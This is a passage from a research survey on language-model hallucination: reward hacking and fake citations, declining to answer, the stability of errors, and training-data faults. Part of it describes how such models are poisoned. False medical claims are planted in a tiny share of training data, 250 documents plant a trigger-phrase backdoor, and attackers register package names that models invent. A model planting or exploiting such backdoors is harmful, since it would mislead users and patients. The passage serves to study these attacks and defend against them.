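A related experiment gives partial support. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, medicine and computing-related science to 12 downloadable models from three families, at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, while the three original base models made up fewer. Asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone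 doesn't explain the rise.

If a reward for looking well sourced caused the fabrication, Naboulsi expected post-training to increase it most on the questions where invention is most tempting, but the experiment did not find this. It had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected effect, but a repeat analysis with 15 models and an 83% chance did not find it either. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when someone asks for them. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Some of the fabrication rates may be too high, because the language model that checked the citations online failed to find some real works during part of the study.

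The low rate in base models does not contradict the bound of Kalai and colleagues, which covers every kind of false statement, not just citations. But it suggests that post-training can make false citations more common, rather than only failing to remove a fault left by pretraining.

### Declining by default

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better incentives cannot cure hallucination, because a Transformer always has to output a next token and has no internal means of detecting that it lacks a fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another pattern of text, so rewarding it would make a model decline to answer more often without making it better at choosing which questions to decline.

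The first point is weak, since "I don't know" is a series of tokens too. Their evidence is a program called a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's claims against a formal database and forces it to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers. This shows that an outside check can work for questions the database covers, but not that a model could never learn to decline appropriately.

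*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives evidence against their second point. It traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and identifies features that push the model to decline to answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppressed the default features and it answered basketball. The default features stayed active for Michael Batkin, an invented name, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

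The model can make the same mistake without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not correctly name one of his papers. So, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov, the model does have an internal signal related to what it has learned, but the signal seems to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the requested fact. This finding comes from a small number of prompts in one model.

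Training that penalised wrong answers could build on the model's existing default of declining to answer, either by raising the level of familiarity needed to switch it off or by tying the familiarity signal more closely to the fact itself.

### Which assumptions matter

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. It showed that a model with good predictions should hallucinate at a certain rate even under ideal conditions. A model can escape the bound by being miscalibrated, so one might hope to prevent hallucination by giving up calibration.

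Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that this is not enough within the older framework. They replace calibration with the innovation rate, the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. Suppose a billion possible statements are absent from the data and at most a million of them are true. If nothing in the data indicates which ones, any new statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that outputs new statements 30% of the time will therefore hallucinate in nearly 30% of its outputs on average, whether or not it is calibrated. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data cannot remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

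The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can correctly output "4,817 + 2,206 = 7,023" even if no training document contains it. The framework also has no independent notion of truth, as Das and Srivastava acknowledge. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

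The 2025 bound avoids the first difficulty. If the data contain a pattern that separates true sums from false ones, a model that has learned it will do well on the yes-or-no test, so err_iiv will be small and the bound low. The stronger claim about singletons applies only to arbitrary facts. The theorem doesn't establish how much of what people ask chatbots is arbitrary in this sense, which would have to be measured.

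### Guessing without sensitivity

None of these bounds depends on the distance between two inputs, so they apply to models of any sensitivity. Suppose a model gives every date a probability of 1/365, regardless of how the question is worded. It is wrong 99.7% of the time, and its sampled answers still differ on nearly every run, as DeepSeek-V3's did.

With greedy decoding, the same model would give the same answer each time it was asked. If that answer were always 1 January, the model would be wrong about roughly 364 people in every 365. The bound would no longer guarantee these errors, because putting all the probability on one date makes δ large. A calibrated model therefore tends to spread its errors about arbitrary facts across many answers, while greedy decoding, or post-training that makes a model more confident, can make those errors stable.

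A model can also make errors because it is not sensitive enough to changes in its input. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s that predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" differ by one word, which should change the answer from "her mind" to "his mind". But the model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities for the next word. If the two prompts are equally common, it makes an error at least half the time.

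Scoring that rewards abstention could increase prompt sensitivity, because it adds another decision boundary. Suppose the confidence target is 75%, and a model is 76% confident in an answer under one wording of a question and 74% confident under another. It should answer the first and decline the second, whereas a test that gave no credit for declining would lead it to give the same answer to both. The expected scores from answering, 0.04 and −0.04, are nearly equal, so the switch hardly affects the model's test result, but a user who reworded the question would see the answer disappear.

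## How many false answers are unstable

On the instability view, rewording a question should change most false answers but few true ones. In February 2026, Ganesh and colleagues tested how often 16 downloadable models, with 2.8 billion to 30 billion weights, change their answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They computed the probability of each option, adjusted for its length, and took the most probable one as the model's answer. This procedure has no randomness, so an answer can change only if the prompt does.

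The type of change depended on the test. For Med-HALT, they put each question's answer options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, whose prompts begin with six example questions and answers, they put the examples in 50 different orders. Wiki-FACTOR, which is built from Wikipedia, has neither answer options nor examples in its prompts, so they used ten machine-written paraphrases.

### Ambiguity and self-consistency

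Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. Self-consistency describes a single question, and is the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same choice. If s_a is the share of versions that lead to choice a, then

self-consistency = Σ_a s_a².

Suppose a test has three questions with 20 versions each. All 20 versions of question 1 lead to A. For question 2, 18 versions lead to A and two to B. For question 3, ten lead to A, six to B and four to C. The self-consistencies are 1, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Ambiguity is 67%, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one version leads to a different answer. Only question 3 falls below the 80% cut-off and counts as prompt-sensitive. Ganesh and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs of 70% and 90% and reached the same conclusions.

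The table gives results for two models as percentages of questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy / ambiguity | Wiki-FACTOR: accuracy / ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy / ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0 / 21.8 | 50.3 / 47.1 | 34.8 / 60.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3 / 17.1 | 48.4 / 42.3 | 34.6 / 31.0 |

Reordering the answer options changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answer on about 60% of the questions in Med-HALT. Its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between orders, because about as many answers became correct as became wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, but its answers changed on half as many questions.

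Ambiguity is measured over all questions, including those a model answers correctly, but it still limits how many false answers can be unstable. Llama2-13B-Chat was wrong on 67% of TruthfulQA questions and its answer changed on 22%, so at most a third of its false answers were unstable. The limit is a third or less for all 16 models, so at least two thirds of their false answers on TruthfulQA stayed the same in all 50 orders. On Med-HALT, between 39% and 93% of Llama2-13B-Chat's false answers must have been unstable, compared with at most 47% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's.

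The contrast between the two tests comes partly from their design. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, which models tend to repeat. One of Llama3-8B-Instruct's stable errors was to name Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, most of the model's unstable answers were numbers. Asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, it chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order of the options. Reordering the options is also a more direct change than reordering the examples before a question, so a fairer comparison would make the same change on both tests.

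About a third of the models' correct answers also depended on the version of the prompt. The models got about 25% to 30% of the questions on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT right, but only 15% to 20% consistently right.

On a test with two possible answers, a model can do no better than guessing whether its answers are stable or unstable. GPT-J-6B judged whether statements were true or false and was right 51% of the time, but its answer to every question changed in at least one of 50 versions. Bloom-7.1B was right 50% of the time on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, but its answer changed on only 0.6% of the claims, presumably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

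### What simple detectors pick up

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four simple scores for detecting hallucinations: the improbability of the chosen option, the entropy over all the options, the similarity between the model's representations of the question with and without the answer, and the probability that the model outputs "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

For each model, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed significantly across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. Four scores and three sets of questions gave 12 comparisons of each kind. The averages differed significantly in six of the comparisons between right and wrong answers, and in 11 of those between stable and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong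 answers.

This fits the poor performance of semantic entropy on the same questions in newer models. But a statistically significant difference can still be small, and averaging over thousands of answers hides how well a score ranks individual ones. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not test stronger detectors, such as those trained on labelled answers.

### Retrieval makes some stable errors unstable

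A common remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased each question in Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER ten ways and added Wikipedia text, found by matching words, to the prompts. With retrieval, many more answers were consistently correct. Among the remaining errors, many that had been stable became unstable, and fewer went from unstable to stable.

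In one example, Llama3-8B-Instruct had to continue a passage about a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, it mostly chose a continuation in which he retired in 1992, and its self-consistency was 0.82. With retrieval, some paraphrases of the passage retrieved a document giving the correct year, 1989, and the model then chose correctly. Other paraphrases retrieved different documents, and the model kept its original answer, so its self-consistency fell to 0.45.

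They attribute the new instability to the search step. On Wiki-FACTOR, the search returned different documents for different paraphrases on 69% to 75% of the questions with unstable answers, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 29% of those with consistently correct answers. The evidence from FEVER is weaker because the search results varied on at least 80% of questions in every category, including those the models always answered correctly.

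The Tarracino answer became less stable because the model sometimes got it right. In a count of unstable answers, this would look like a decline, even though the model gave fewer false answers than before.

### Free-form answers and repeated errors

People usually ask chatbots open questions, but Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple choice because grading free text would require another language model, whose errors would affect the results. Other researchers grade free text this way anyway, but most of them change only the random seed, not the prompt. An error that persists across seeds might still change if the prompt were reworded.

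Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

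The criterion has two opposite biases. An answer that appears 95% of the time will appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so many nearly stable errors count as inconsistent. However, the low temperature makes answers more uniform, so some errors that would vary at a temperature of 1 count as self-consistent.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. This gap is almost guaranteed, since a model that repeats an error 15 times has very low semantic entropy. It is more informative that small networks trained on the models' hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 against 0.86 to 0.96. This suggests that the hidden states behind repeated errors are also more like those behind correct answers.

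Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, set a relative threshold. They counted a false answer as a "delusion" if the model's samples agreed on it more than they agreed, on average, on its correct answers. The results for TriviaQA were:

| Model | False answers (% of questions) | High-agreement false answers (% of questions) | High-agreement share of false answers (%) |
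|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 5.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 12.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7 | 10.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4 | 9.2 | 53.2 |

From the smaller to the larger Qwen model, high-agreement errors fell only from 12.8% to 10.4% of questions, while other errors fell from 27.0% to 14.3%. This matches Tan and colleagues' finding that scale mainly removes unstable errors. But the pattern is not universal. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the high-agreement share rose from 24.5% to 56.2% between the two Llama models but fell from 31.5% to 21.7% between the two Qwen models.

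The threshold differs from model to model, so the shares are not strictly comparable. The shares depend even more on how confidence is measured. On TriviaQA, 17% of Mistral's false answers were high-confidence errors when confidence was measured by agreement between samples, but up to 92% were when the model stated its confidence in words.

The share of errors that count as stable also depends heavily on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled three answers from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and kept the questions on which none of the three was right. They called an error stable if at least two of the answers agreed. When they compared answers by shared words, 59% to 77% of the errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were stable, depending on the set of questions. When they required each answer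 to imply the other, 23% to 56% were stable.

Their selection of questions also removes many unstable errors from the count. If a model names the correct drug target in one sample and a wrong one in the next two, they exclude the question because one sample was right, even though the other two were false. Requiring only two of three samples to agree is also a lenient test. When they drew 18 samples instead of three from one model, about a fifth of the labels changed.

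The same study shows that stability depends on the model as well as the question. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. There were 347 questions that both models got wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA's errors were stable and Dream's were not, while the reverse was true on 17. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

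### Confident errors on facts a model has learned

Changing the seed and changing the wording can give opposite results about whether the same error is stable. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five sampled ones. They then placed the questions in two new settings, one in which a child asks for help with a school project and one in which two students named Alice and Bob are taking a test. Some answers became wrong, and the researchers measured the model's certainty in those answers using the probability of the first token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy.

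Between 10% and 40% of these false answers exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The high-certainty errors overlapped between the two settings more than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of the same size.

If only the seed varied, many of these errors would count as stable. But they are unstable under a change of prompt, because the model answers correctly when asked the plain question. They are the clearest cases of a false answer caused by a change that should not matter, although the Alice and Bob prompt arguably invites mistakes by saying that Bob needs only half marks to pass and should guess. The 10% to 40% figure is a share of false answers on questions a model can answer, so it doesn't measure how common such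 errors are among all falsehoods.

### Newer models

There is less evidence on commercial models from 2025 and 2026. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave consistent but wrong answers at rates of 6.4% and 5.3% under paraphrasing, and 5.3% and 4.4% when the order of the options changed. If these are shares of all questions, such answers would make up about half of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about a quarter of the errors of one that is wrong 20% of the time.

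Stable errors also occur in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured whether models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same sequence of actions each time they attempted a task. On hard tasks, models behaved consistently in 61 task-model pairs, and 52 of these ended in a result scored as wrong. The paper judges about 70% of the 52 to be real cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer. On easy tasks, most of the models got more correct results when they behaved consistently. Consistency is therefore a sign of correctness only on tasks that a model usually gets right.

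Different models can share their stable errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 also shared significantly more wrong answers than expected with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Opus 4.7. On one question, every model chose D although the answer key lists B. If the key is wrong, a correct answer has been counted as a stable error.

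Free-form errors overlap much less. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The overlap should be higher if most stable errors were popular myths in every model's training data, though the larger Llama model probably also reduced it by answering many of the questions correctly.

### What each view can absorb

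The TruthfulQA results contradict the instability view as a general account of false answers. Shuffling examples is probably a weak test, just as random noise is for images, and a search for the worst rewording would probably change more false answers. But the same searches change true answers too. In *Hallucination-R1*, trying five paraphrases of each question overturned most of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B had first got right. If almost every answer is unstable under the worst rewording, instability doesn't distinguish false answers from true ones. The view can still explain the errors found by Simhi and colleagues, and some of the unstable medical answers.

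The accuracy–stability trade-off allows for both stable and unstable errors, since a stable method can miss a tumour every time and an unstable one can show one that isn't there. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that larger models were more accurate and made fewer unstable errors, because a trade-off suggests that higher accuracy should reduce stability. Larger models may have learned more, which would relax the limit that the trade-off describes.

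The missing-knowledge view doesn't cover learned misconceptions, so stable errors don't contradict it. But the newer results cast doubt on Farquhar and colleagues' estimate that confabulations make up a large part of all errors. That may have been true of 2023 models and may be less true of larger ones. The missing-knowledge view also has trouble explaining confident errors on facts that a model can recall under a plainer prompt. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and, separately, by how certain it is.

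The bounds of Kalai and colleagues hold for any mixture of stable and unstable errors, so the figures in this section can neither refute nor support them. Simhi and colleagues did report a result that fits the idea that post-training can concentrate a model's scattered guesses. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the version trained to follow instructions had a certainty of at least 0.9.

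### A measurement that would settle the share

*The Detectability Gap* alone reports shares of stable errors from 7% to 77%, and much of the spread comes from cut-offs, matching rules and the choice of which errors to count. Researchers can use a simpler procedure that needs no cut-off. They ask a free-form question in a randomly chosen wording and check the answer. If it is false, they ask again in the same wording with a new seed, and once more in a different wording that people have checked has the same meaning. They then count how often the same false answer comes back.

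Suppose this produces 400 false answers, of which 280 return under the same wording and 200 under a different one. Then 30% are unstable across seeds alone and 50% across wordings, so rewording adds 20 percentage points. The same count is needed for true answers. If 380 of 400 true answers returned under a different wording, false answers would be much less stable than true ones, as the instability view requires. If only 210 did, the model would be sensitive to wording in general, and its true answers would be almost as unstable as its false ones.

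About 400 false answers are enough to estimate the share that are unstable to within five percentage points. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions would have to answer about 4,000 to produce that many. The questions should be typical of what people ask, because a test of misconceptions will produce mostly stable errors and a test of obscure dates mostly unstable ones.

Grading is the remaining difficulty, because a language model has to judge whether an answer is false and whether two answers mean the same thing. Some falsehoods can be checked without a language model. For example, models that write code sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist, and a program can look up each name in the public registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) does this for five frontier models. It describes an earlier study of 16 models that found 205,474 different invented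 names in 576,000 outputs, 81% of them each produced by only one model. A program can also count how often an invented name recurs by matching the text exactly. The lookup has to happen promptly, because an attacker can register an invented name, and the registry will then list it as real.

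## Whether small faults in training data cause hallucination

If a model gives the same false answer however a question is worded, the cause is probably in its weights, which are learned from the training data. A model can clearly repeat a myth that appears in thousands of training documents. It is less clear whether a few bad examples can also cause false outputs on unrelated subjects, and if so, how few are enough.

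### Mismatched sentence pairs

Translation networks learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same in two languages. Software collects many of these pairs from the web, and it sometimes matches a sentence with the translation of a different one. Raunak and colleagues, who had linked fragile translations to memorised sentences, also tested what such mismatches do. They took 160,000 German–English pairs and added 21,000 wrong ones, about 12% of the total. They made the wrong pairs from a second collection of translations, in four patterns:

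- All different: 21,000 source sentences, each with its own unrelated translation.
- Repeated translations: 21,000 different source sentences that share just 21 unrelated translations, so that each translation appears 1,000 times.
- Repeated sources: 21 source sentences, each appearing 1,000 times with a different unrelated translation every time.
- Repeated pairs: 21 wrong pairs, each appearing 1,000 times.

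They trained one network on each pattern and another on the clean pairs alone. Every network then translated the same 21 sentences from the second collection. Only the repeated-sources and repeated-pairs networks had trained on these sentences. The table gives the number of hallucinated translations out of 21.

| Wrong pairs added | German to English | English to German | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
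| None | 0 | 0 | An ordinary translation |
| All different | 7 | 3 | Fluent text unrelated to the source |
| Repeated translations | 9 | 2 | A wrong translation copied whole from the training data |
| Repeated sources | 16 | 10 | Phrases repeated in a loop |
| Repeated pairs | 21 | 21 | The wrong translation learned by heart |

One of the German sentences describes an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future. The clean network translated it correctly. The repeated-translations network produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced such a victory, and the repeated-pairs network produced "that is what she said".

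The outputs are consistent with how each pattern affects training. If 1,000 unrelated sources are all paired with the same English sentence, the network reduces its training error by producing that sentence whatever the source. If one source is paired with 1,000 different translations, no single translation is a good prediction, so the safest next word is one that is common everywhere. Choosing common words repeatedly probably produces the loops. Raunak and colleagues suggest that the patterns put different demands on the encoder and the decoder, but they did not test this in detail.

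The all-different and repeated-translations networks hallucinated on sentences that were new to them, so the fault spread, but not far. On the test set of the original collection, the networks scored between 33.3 and 34.0 on the BLEU measure of overlap (here on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 33.7 for the clean network. The fault may have stayed limited because every sentence the networks saw from the second collection had a wrong translation, so they could learn to treat sentences of that style differently from the rest. Real web data mixes right and wrong pairs of the same style, which should do less harm.

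The rates are also rough, because one sentence more or less changes a rate by almost five percentage points. Nine hallucinations out of 21 are compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 63%.

### Training on translations that a model made

Developers often train one translation network on the output of another. In distillation, a network translates the source sentences of its own training data, and a second network learns from the results. In back-translation, a network translates ordinary text from the target language into the source language, which creates new sentence pairs for training. Any hallucinations in the first network's output become training data for the second.

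Raunak and colleagues used their faulty networks in both ways and counted the bad pairs with a program. It flagged translations that were among the 1% least similar in meaning to their sources and that also either repeated the same words over and over or appeared as the translation of several different sources.

The original 160,000 pairs contained 41 such translations. The number rose to 120 when the clean network retranslated the same sentences, and to 688, about 0.4% of the sentences, when the repeated-translations network did. That network's BLEU score on this collection had hardly changed, because an average score does not reveal a fault of this size.

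When each network back-translated a million English sentences, the program flagged 5,009 translations from the all-different network and 7,280 from the repeated-translations network. It considered only the least similar 1%, so it could flag at most 10,000. Without that restriction, the repeated-translations network gave the same output for several different sources in about 176,000 cases, compared with about 7,600 for the all-different network. In this case, 21 wrong translations in the training data led to a fault in about a sixth of the new data.

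The other two networks produced only 3 and 12 flagged translations, but the program detected few loops, so these low counts are weak evidence about the repeated-sources network. Raunak and colleagues did not train another network on the new data. The experiment therefore shows that hallucinations multiply in the data, but not how many of them the next network would repeat.

### Medical falsehoods

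The 12% fault in the translation experiment is not small, but Alber, Yang and colleagues studied a much smaller one in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one part in 100,000, led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm.

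Such a small share can matter because the researchers aimed the falsehoods at particular medical topics, each of which may make up only a tiny part of the dataset. Suppose that 0.002% of a dataset concerns one vaccine. If someone adds falsehoods about that vaccine amounting to 0.001% of the dataset, a third of the training data about the vaccine will be false.

The models' scores on standard tests did not reveal the damage. Futurism's news article *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models performed just as well as clean ones. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that fine-tuning models (training them further on a smaller dataset) with false medical examples also left their scores on medical benchmarks about the same. A test with a thousand questions on all of medicine may contain none about the corrupted topic.

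### A fixed number of documents

The share of bad data may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to affect a larger model. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

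The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

Souly and colleagues measured the trigger's effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, while phrases that resembled the trigger had hardly any effect. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switching. They did not test whether such a fault survives post-training.

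These models learned to produce gibberish, which is not a hallucination because nobody would take it for a statement of fact. The number of documents needed may also not stay constant for false claims. Nothing in the clean text contradicts an association with a phrase that appears nowhere else, whereas a false claim about a common drug is contradicted by the true statements about it. As datasets grow, the number of true statements grows too, so more false ones might be needed to outweigh them. For a subject with little other coverage, a fixed number of false documents could still be enough. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

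### True facts that are new to the model

Training data can cause false answers even when it contains no errors. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions with correct answers, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They varied the share of facts that were new to the model.

To find out which facts those were, they asked the model every question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. With each set, they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, 170 in all. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if all ten greedy answers were right. If only some of the greedy answers were right, the fact counted as "maybe known", which in effect means the model's answer was sensitive to the prompt.

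The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it fitted the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, at the point of best performance on separate questions, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data made almost no difference. With longer training it learned them all, and its answers to other questions got worse. They summarised the relationship as

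accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the fine-tuning set. The formula gives 44.2% for a model that has fitted a set of known facts only, and 28.6% for one that has fitted a set of unknown facts only.

The lost answers included facts that the model had reliably recalled before. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on highly known questions was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after full training. After fine-tuning on highly known facts, its accuracy was 98.7% with early stopping and 98.4% after full training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data, although the penalty for unknown facts was smaller there, 3.0 instead of 8.3.

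Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to give answers it had no basis for. They also tested replacing the answers to questions about unknown facts with "I don't know" in the training data. The model then declined to answer about 40% of test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly, whether or not training stopped early. With the original answers, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued.

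Fine-tuning on "maybe known" facts had the opposite effect from fine-tuning on unknown ones. It raised accuracy on other "maybe known" questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on highly known facts, with hardly any loss elsewhere. Fine-tuning on facts that a model recalls only under some prompts seems to make its recall more reliable.

The original experiment used one model, but later ones have found the same effect in others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall. The drop was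 smaller with Alpaca, a more realistic set of ordinary instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it had started.

### Guessing or interference

The model could have lost answers because it learned to guess or because stored facts interfered with each other. Teaching a model many new facts in a way that limits interference can separate these explanations. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets train a model equally well to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so if guessing were the cause, both should cause similar losses.

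They did not. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 places of each kind, the damage rose with the similarity between the new names and real cities in the model's own representations before fine-tuning:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
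| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name made from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with the kind of interference that superposition causes. Let k_new be the list of numbers by which the model represents the new place and k_old the one for a real city. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes Greece's score for Milan by

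η · A · (k_new · k_old),

where η is the learning rate and A depends only on the answers. If the two representations have nothing in common, their product is zero and Milan is unaffected. Over M new facts these pushes have mixed signs, so they partly cancel, and their typical total grows no faster than r√M, where r is the typical overlap. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the total exceeds the logit margin between Italy and the runner-up.

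The formula does not fit all of the data if the similarities in the table are taken as the overlaps. r√M is 0.45 × 1,000 = 450 for a million random identifiers and 0.71 × 100 = 71 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should have done far more damage, but they lowered the score by at most 4 points, while the names lowered it by 10.3. Some of the measured similarity may be common to all inputs and cause no interference. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which conditions do more damage, but with these overlaps it predicts the wrong one. The experiments are good evidence that similar names matter, and weaker evidence for this formula.

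The researchers tested a remedy called self-distillation, and its success supports the explanation that interference in the output scores causes the forgetting. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model during further training whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights instead left the loss almost as large as before. Training only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

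Guessing is still a plausible part of the explanation, since interference between similar names does not obviously explain the damage Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated kinds of question. Their test with "I don't know" can't show whether guessing contributed, because it removed both the guessing and the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a third possible mechanism. They invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them, so they knew which facts it had seen. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute, such as field of study, covered only people new to the model. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already learned about.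 Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata, an open database.

When Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with new facts and kept the remaining known ones, accuracy fell slowly until the new facts dominated. When they removed the known examples instead, accuracy dropped sharply even at a low share of new facts. So a small batch of entirely unfamiliar material can do more harm than a larger amount mixed with familiar material. The translation experiment also had an unmixed batch, since all the pairs from its second collection were wrong.

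Dang and colleagues also measured the model's attention to the person's name just before it produced the answer. Learning new facts lowered this attention, and models that lost more of it made more errors. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this pattern suggests the model relied less on who the question was about and more on the wording around the name. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, even where the meaning differed.

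### Which of these effects is sensitivity

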